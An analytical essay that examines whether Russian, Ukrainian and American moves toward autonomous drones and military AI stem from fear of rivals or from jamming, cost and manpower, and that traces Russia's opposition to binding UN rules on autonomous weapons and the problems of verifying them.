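Politicians in Washington and Moscow have cited the other country's AI ambitions as a reason to do more. In 2017 Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In 2020 the American congressman Will Hurd quoted him in support of a national AI strategy, and warned that "China or Russia will" set "the rules of the road for AI" if the United States does not. Sergei Boyarsky, a senior member of the Russian parliament's committee on information policy, replied that the space race had given way to an AI race and that Russia was ready to compete.

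This exchange, which Edmonds and colleagues reported in CNA's 2021 study, resembles the start of Jervis's spiral, but neither man ordered a weapon. A decision is a reaction to a rival's AI only if the state would have decided differently had the rival made less progress. Speeches are poor evidence of that, because officials who want money for a programme will mention a rival whether or not the rival prompted the programme. Better evidence comes from when a state acted, what it bought, and whether something else explains the purchase equally well.

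### What Russian officers read into American plans

CNA found that Russian military writers recognised the risks of fully autonomous weapons but thought such weapons inevitable. Edmonds and colleagues wrote that this view "appears to arise" from how Russians perceived American and Chinese intentions. They gave no source for that sentence, and their executive summary mentions only the United States. The articles they cite around it only partly support the claim.

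In 2018, three authors in the Russian journal *Weapons and Economics* worried that future systems might set their own goals and leave the operator with nothing to do, and that AI had too little training data to produce bold or inventive plans. Neither concern depends on what a rival is doing. Colonel General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, who heads the General Staff's academy, wrote in the journal *Military Thought* in January 2021 that trends in military AI made greater autonomy inevitable and that Russia had to plan for it. Those trends presumably include American and Chinese programmes, but he also said Russia had a leading role in them, so he doesn't sound alarmed.

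In the same issue, Colonel D.V. Galkin and two co-authors came closer to expressing fear of a rival. They argued that Russia needed AI to support its decisions because of the American concept of "global strike", which involves hitting distant targets at short notice. Russian planners had watched American air campaigns in Yugoslavia, Iraq and Libya, and wanted AI to help their air defences cope with many fast missiles at once. Similarly, the nuclear weapons that Putin unveiled in 2018, some of which may steer themselves, were meant to get past American missile defences. In these cases Russia was reacting to American missiles and interceptors, and would have had the same reasons to act if the Americans had no AI.

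The best example of Russian officers trying to read American intentions in AI concerns nuclear command. In 2019 two American authors argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needed a "dead hand". This is the nickname of Perimeter, a Soviet system, probably still in use, that can order a retaliatory strike if an attack has incapacitated the country's leaders. Galkin and his co-authors discussed the article and a contrasting report from the American research organisation RAND but, according to Edmonds and colleagues, did not mention that the director of JAIC, the Pentagon's AI office, had publicly rejected the idea in September 2019.

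Even so, the Russian authors did not recommend automatic launches. They wanted AI to analyse the situation and people to take the final decision.

Other Russian officials gave reasons unrelated to a rival's AI. Vitaly Davydov, deputy director of the Advanced Research Foundation, said in 2020 that no country that wanted people to stop dying on the battlefield would give up combat robots. In 2021 Viktor Bondarev, a former head of the Aerospace Forces, said that developed countries, including Russia, had serious demographic problems.

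By November 2026 the ministry was arguing from experience instead of predictions. Deputy Defence Minister Shcherbinin told Сотак that the use of AI in combat was a reality, that denying it was pointless, and that AI had become a key factor in gaining a military advantage. He named no rival there. He did compare Russian systems with those of Palantir and Anduril, so American companies are still a benchmark, but that does not necessarily mean they motivate what Russia does.

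### Why Ukraine shares its battlefield data

On 12 March 2026 Ukraine's Defence Minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies could use Ukrainian battlefield data to train drone software, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). ArmyInform's *Ukraine Becomes the First in the World to Open Access* (2026) reported him as saying that Ukraine had to defeat Russia in every technological cycle and that AI was one of the main areas of this competition.

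The data includes millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. Like Ukrainian companies before them, partners train their models on a government platform and cannot take the footage away. CEPA reports that each company gets data suited to its needs.

Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, explain these terms as a way to gain influence over partners. Ukraine does not hand over the videos, so a partner cannot take them and leave. A partner that left would lose the new footage that keeps its models current, and Ukraine can change or withdraw permission. Steckler and Winter-Levy think Ukraine's immediate goal is to keep American military support.

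The United States has reason to accept such terms because it is short of good military data. Its warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, but a Navy technology official said the service captured only "minuscule percentages" of it.

Ukraine would probably have opened its battlefield data even if Russian drones had contained no AI. Russia's war would still have produced the footage and made Ukraine dependent on its allies. Ukraine would still have needed drones that could fly through jamming and wanted to tie its allies to its defence. Battlefield data also loses value as the fighting changes, so Ukraine had good reason to trade it early. Russian progress in AI may have added urgency, but none of the terms of the offer depend on it.

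### China's numbers and Ukraine's lesson

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, the Pentagon's first large programme for cheap autonomous weapons. She described it as an answer to China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. Autonomy appealed to her because it would let the United States field large numbers of weapons without a pilot for each. She was not responding to a particular advance in Chinese AI.

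The Pentagon planned to field several thousand systems by 2025 but delivered only hundreds, according to Steckler and Winter-Levy. They attribute the country's trouble keeping pace with Ukraine to the loss of American manufacturing and a decades-long preference for elaborate weapons. Fear of China led the Pentagon to start the programme but did not speed up production.

The Trump administration later launched Drone Dominance, a series of competitions for more than $1 billion in contracts. In a July 2025 memo on drones, Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that America's adversaries together produced millions of cheap drones a year, without singling out one country. SkyFall, a Ukrainian company, won the first phase of Drone Dominance by a wide margin in March 2026. It makes fibre-optic drones, which need a pilot, so its win is little evidence that autonomy was the Pentagon's top priority.

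Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-assisted targeting. He said that "Ukraine's lesson" was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", and that no single type of drone wins wars. The reasons Vincent quotes do not include a Russian or Chinese lead. *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (Reuters, 2026) adds a financial motive, since the Pentagon wants systems that cost less than its conventional weapons.

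The command does not exist yet. An interim team called Project Agincourt is preparing it for a target date of 1 October 2027, and Congress still has to pass some of the necessary legislation. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that two months after Hegseth's announcement, the team's leaders had issued a memo setting deadlines.

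American planners seem to see China as the more important rival and to draw mainly lessons about how to fight from Russia's war in Ukraine. They are learning these lessons chiefly from Ukraine, a friendly country, so they are imitating a partner more than responding to fear of a rival.

NATO's 2022 strategy calls Russia the most significant and direct threat to the allies. In September 2025, two days after about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, NATO launched Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen the defence of its eastern members. The timing leaves little doubt that Russia prompted this decision. But there is no public sign that AI in the drones influenced it, and cheap drones flying fixed routes would have exposed the same gaps in air defence.

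### Four other reasons to automate

Jamming explains the automation of Russian and Ukrainian drones better than fear of the enemy's AI does. Both armies first automated the final approach, where the radio link tends to fail, and also tried other ways to keep the pilot in control, such as cables. This is what an army troubled mainly by jammers would do, whereas one that feared falling behind in AI would presumably want drones that choose their own targets as soon as possible. Steckler and Winter-Levy likewise attribute most failed drone missions to the vulnerable radio link. This is still a case of action and reaction, but each army is reacting to the other's jammers.

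Russia has taken heavy losses for small gains of territory, so saving soldiers' lives seems less important to it in practice than Davydov's and Bondarev's statements suggest. A shortage of trained pilots is a more convincing motive, since Russia has struggled to recruit them and people can learn to use terminal guidance quickly. Ukraine has a much smaller population than Russia, so it has more reason to replace soldiers with machines.

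Cost explains the general interest in drones well. Steckler and Winter-Levy note that the United States has fired million-dollar missiles at drones in the Middle East, while Ukraine builds thousands of interceptor drones at a fraction of the price. Cost explains autonomy less well, since a remotely piloted drone can be just as cheap. But if a cheap guidance module makes hits more likely, an army needs fewer drones, so one that automates because of jamming may also save money.

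Industry has a strong interest in this, and the Pentagon has given it a formal role. Alongside the new command, Hegseth announced Project Meridian, which will identify the technologies that American forces need for future wars. Its directors include Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the weapons company Anduril, who attended the speech as a guest. Executives will therefore help define needs that their own companies may be paid to meet. This doesn't show that they lobbied for the command. A Ukrainian company also came first in the opening round of Drone Dominance, which would have been unlikely if American manufacturers controlled Pentagon drone purchases.

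Fear of a rival probably matters most where armies have no recent fighting to learn from. Russian and Ukrainian engineers find out within weeks whether a guidance module works. But American planners preparing for a war over Taiwan must estimate what China will have, and Replicator was a response to such an estimate.

### Russia's case against new rules

Russia took part in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons from 2014 but opposed binding rules. Edmonds and colleagues identified three main arguments in its statements from 2017 to 2020. Russia argued that a ban might hold back useful civilian technology because states had not agreed on a definition of the weapons. It also said that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already covered them, and that discussion was premature because they did not exist yet. In September 2020 Russia stayed away from a meeting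 it had tried to postpone.

The third argument has held up worst, given the evidence about the V2U and the drones over Zaporizhzhia. Shcherbinin's remark that it is pointless to deny AI's use in combat also counts against it, although he was speaking of AI in general. The working characterization that states adopted in September 2026 partly answers the first argument. The second remains a serious legal position. Most governments accept that existing law applies but disagree about whether it is specific enough.

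Russia has also voted against resolutions on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly, where it has no veto. It opposed one that passed by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023 and another that passed by 166 to 3 in December 2024. It voted no again in 2025, this time joined by the United States, which had supported the earlier resolutions. The resolutions are not binding, but the votes show how few governments share Russia's view.

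Edmonds and colleagues thought that Russia, as a late entrant to AI, wanted to avoid legal limits on its development. A country that believes it is behind has reason to oppose rules that might keep it there. If they are right, Russia's view of its rivals may have influenced its diplomacy more than its drone development.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva for five days to decide what should follow their talks on autonomous weapons. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes how Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday in a dispute over the rights of observers. But a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted one within a year.

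Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how delegates then weakened the text behind closed doors.

| Time | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate" an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions |
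| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 version. The head of its delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow allowing negotiations of any kind. On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. This wording leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, and under the consensus rule any one state can block a binding one.

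Løvold supports a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, so who objected to what is less certain than the final wording. Russia raised the last objections, but it was not isolated. The day before the outcome, the headline of Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) mentioned only Russia, but Løvold also holds the United States responsible for helping to weaken the text in both September and November. The Science Diplomat reported that Washington had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

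States that want binding rules could negotiate outside the convention, as they did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. Russia, China and the United States never joined the mine treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland started to leave it, citing the threat from Russia. Their decision is a clearer case of fear changing what states do than any in military AI. It also suggests that members of a ban on autonomous weapons would face pressure to leave if a hostile neighbour had not joined.

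### Checking a limit on software

Any binding limit would also need a way to check that states were complying. Software can change after an inspection, and a single setting may decide whether a drone waits for a pilot's approval or attacks without it. An inspector who watched a test flight would see only the setting in use that day. To learn more, the inspector would need the code and the trained network, which a state at war is unlikely to hand over because they would reveal what the drone recognises and so how to fool it.

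Investigators can sometimes learn more after an attack, as they did in Zaporizhzhia, where one of the recovered computers was not encrypted. Russia could prevent this by encrypting all such computers. A rule that relies on inspecting wreckage would give armies another reason to hide their software.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a different method in 2013, in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. An army would record each attack, including the operator's decision, and calculate a short code from the record. If someone changed the record, it would no longer match the code. The army could keep its records secret and show investigators only those for a disputed attack. This could help an honest army prove that a person had approved a strike. The method would not reveal a drone that the army had left out of the system, and in a war it would be hard to establish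 who had launched that drone.

Narrower limits may be more practical than a ban on all autonomous weapons. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. It wanted to restrict the others by type of target, area and length of use, and to keep them away from civilians. The attack on the petrol station would have broken the restriction on use near civilians even though people chose the place, so investigators would not have needed to determine how autonomous the drone was.

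A ban on targeting people is hard to enforce. If software recovered from a drone lists "person" among the objects it can recognise, that would be suspicious. But many freely available image-recognition networks can recognise people before a developer changes anything. Investigators would have to show that the drone used this ability to attack people and not, for example, to avoid them.

The narrowest proposal is that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to this in November 2024, and Galkin and his co-authors recommended the same for Russia. Neither the US nor China can inspect the other's launch software, but each has its own reason to comply, because it would also be destroyed if its AI started a nuclear war by mistake.
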